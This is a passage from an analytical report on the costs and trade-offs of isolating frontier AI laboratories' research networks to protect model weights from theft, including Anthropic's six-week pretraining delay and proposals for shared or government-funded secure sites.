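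El Capitan shows that a large cluster can do useful research behind a classified boundary, but not that the boundary slows research only a little. Weapons scientists maintain some of their software for decades, while AI researchers may rewrite theirs every week. The laboratory that runs El Capitan also has a government budget and no commercial rival that might overtake it within a few months.

### Whether an isolated laboratory would fall behind

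Some developers who have worked on isolated military networks say the work is annoying but manageable. They expect AI engineers to adapt if the engineers understand why isolation matters, and think a wealthy AI company could build a more comfortable isolated network than most governments have. They also recommend starting early, while the stakes are still low. If researchers complain then about losing the right to work from home, the company can try opening a secure office near them, whereas in a crisis the security team would probably tell them to come in.

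This experience is relevant to whether people will tolerate the restrictions, but it does not measure what they lose. Most of it comes from organisations whose staff had no more convenient place to do the same secret work, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes the Red Zone can leave for a competitor.

Even a modest loss of speed matters when competitors are close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If isolation slowed a laboratory by 10%, it would fall 1.2 months further behind its planned progress each year. An American rival two months behind would then catch up in 20 months, and a Chinese rival six months behind would catch up in five years.

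Theft could end the six-month lead over the Chinese rival at once. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months of progress a year, or 20% of that lead. If the laboratory cares only about its lead, isolation that slows research by 10% is therefore worthwhile when it lowers the annual chance of a successful theft by at least 20 percentage points. A 30% slowdown would require a reduction of 60 points. Harm from misuse or sabotage would strengthen the case for isolation. The case would be weaker if a stolen model saved the rival less than six months, which might happen because the thief would still lack the research team and perhaps the computing power.

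A laboratory that isolates alone also loses ground to American competitors, which share most of the benefit when it prevents a foreign theft. Nevo cites Google DeepMind as an example of what companies choose under such competition. Its plan to protect models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties aimed only for SL2, a security level too low to stop criminal syndicates.

If all American laboratories slowed by the same amount, their ranking among themselves would not change, but they would all lose some of their lead over foreign laboratories.

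### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pretraining its next model from that month to January is the best recent evidence of how much delay a leading company will accept for security. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through an especially dangerous period safely. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

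The company also gave up staff time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, but the rise is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

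If a $10 billion cluster stood idle for six weeks, its owner would lose about $288 million. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's accelerators stood idle, because other research continued. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, though the transfer of staff makes it less likely that the announcement was only for show.

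Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland's group estimates that if this practice continued the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. By this estimate, a short wait before using each new model matters more than a single six-week delay. Isolation would also impose recurring waits, so Anthropic's willingness to delay one training run is weak evidence of whether it would accept years of slower experiments.

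Earlier in 2026, laboratories paused training only after something had gone wrong. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. The November delay is stronger evidence of what a company will do voluntarily. None of these decisions involved disconnecting a research network.

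### Sharing the cost

A developer can reduce costs by isolating only part of its work. In the example cluster, a 10% loss of machine time costs $250 million a year if it affects the whole cluster, but $50 million if it affects only a fifth. The SL5 draft takes this approach by applying its strictest rules to the weight enclaves, although it also isolates the surrounding network. The drawback is that someone has to decide which models are valuable enough to protect. The draft leaves that decision to the company, which saves money and time whenever it decides that a model does not qualify. As models improve, most of the cluster may also fall under the strictest rules.

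Several developers could share an isolated site, and each would pay much less than it would alone, because guards, hardware inspections and a secure building shell cost nearly as much for one tenant as for four. But the tenants would be competitors with valuable secrets, and each would have to trust the others' staff. Separate enclaves would protect them better but use up some of the savings. A shared site would also put several companies' models in one place for an intelligence service to target, and an attack on its power supply could stop all of them at once.

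Governments could pay for isolation because they would share in the benefit. Nevo proposes facilities owned by the US government and run by public-private partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He would start with small pilots that run already trained models, then move to larger sites that could train models if the pilots worked. The pilots could serve government users and, in an emergency, securely house a model found to be dangerous only after training. RAND recommends its sealed inference sites for similar users, so the same pilots could test both ideas.

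The think tank IFP, which published Nevo's proposal, argues more generally that the government should help lower costs when its policy requires companies to take risks faster. It recommends using existing federal financing programmes and forming a security partnership with industry. Some private money is already available where the government is the customer. In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US agencies, though that total includes computers and regions much less isolated than its top-secret cloud.

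Taxpayers might reasonably object to paying for the security of very wealthy companies, especially if those companies keep the profits. A loan, or a requirement to reserve capacity for public use, would partly answer this objection. Public ownership also gives officials a say in who may use the machines and when, which could make developers hesitate to put their best models there. Companies too small to qualify for help might find it harder to compete. Government sites can also be breached, as classified networks have been.

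A rule that applied to every frontier developer would cost the government less, because companies would pay for isolation and pass some of the cost on to customers. It would also remove much of the disadvantage a company would face if it isolated its systems alone. But the rule would not cover foreign developers, and regulators would have to choose a standard before anyone knew how much it slowed research.

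The Harris brothers suggest starting with a small prototype, such as a group of eight accelerators with a simulated network, rather than a whole data centre. Security teams could build and attack it quickly, then correct the design before anyone paid for a larger version. The brothers want funding for such prototypes to tolerate failures, as venture capital does, because some designs will not be secure enough. Researchers could work behind the same barriers during the tests, which would give a first measurement of the delays. The results will be much less useful if they arrive after companies have finished their next data centres, because secure rooms are hard to add later.
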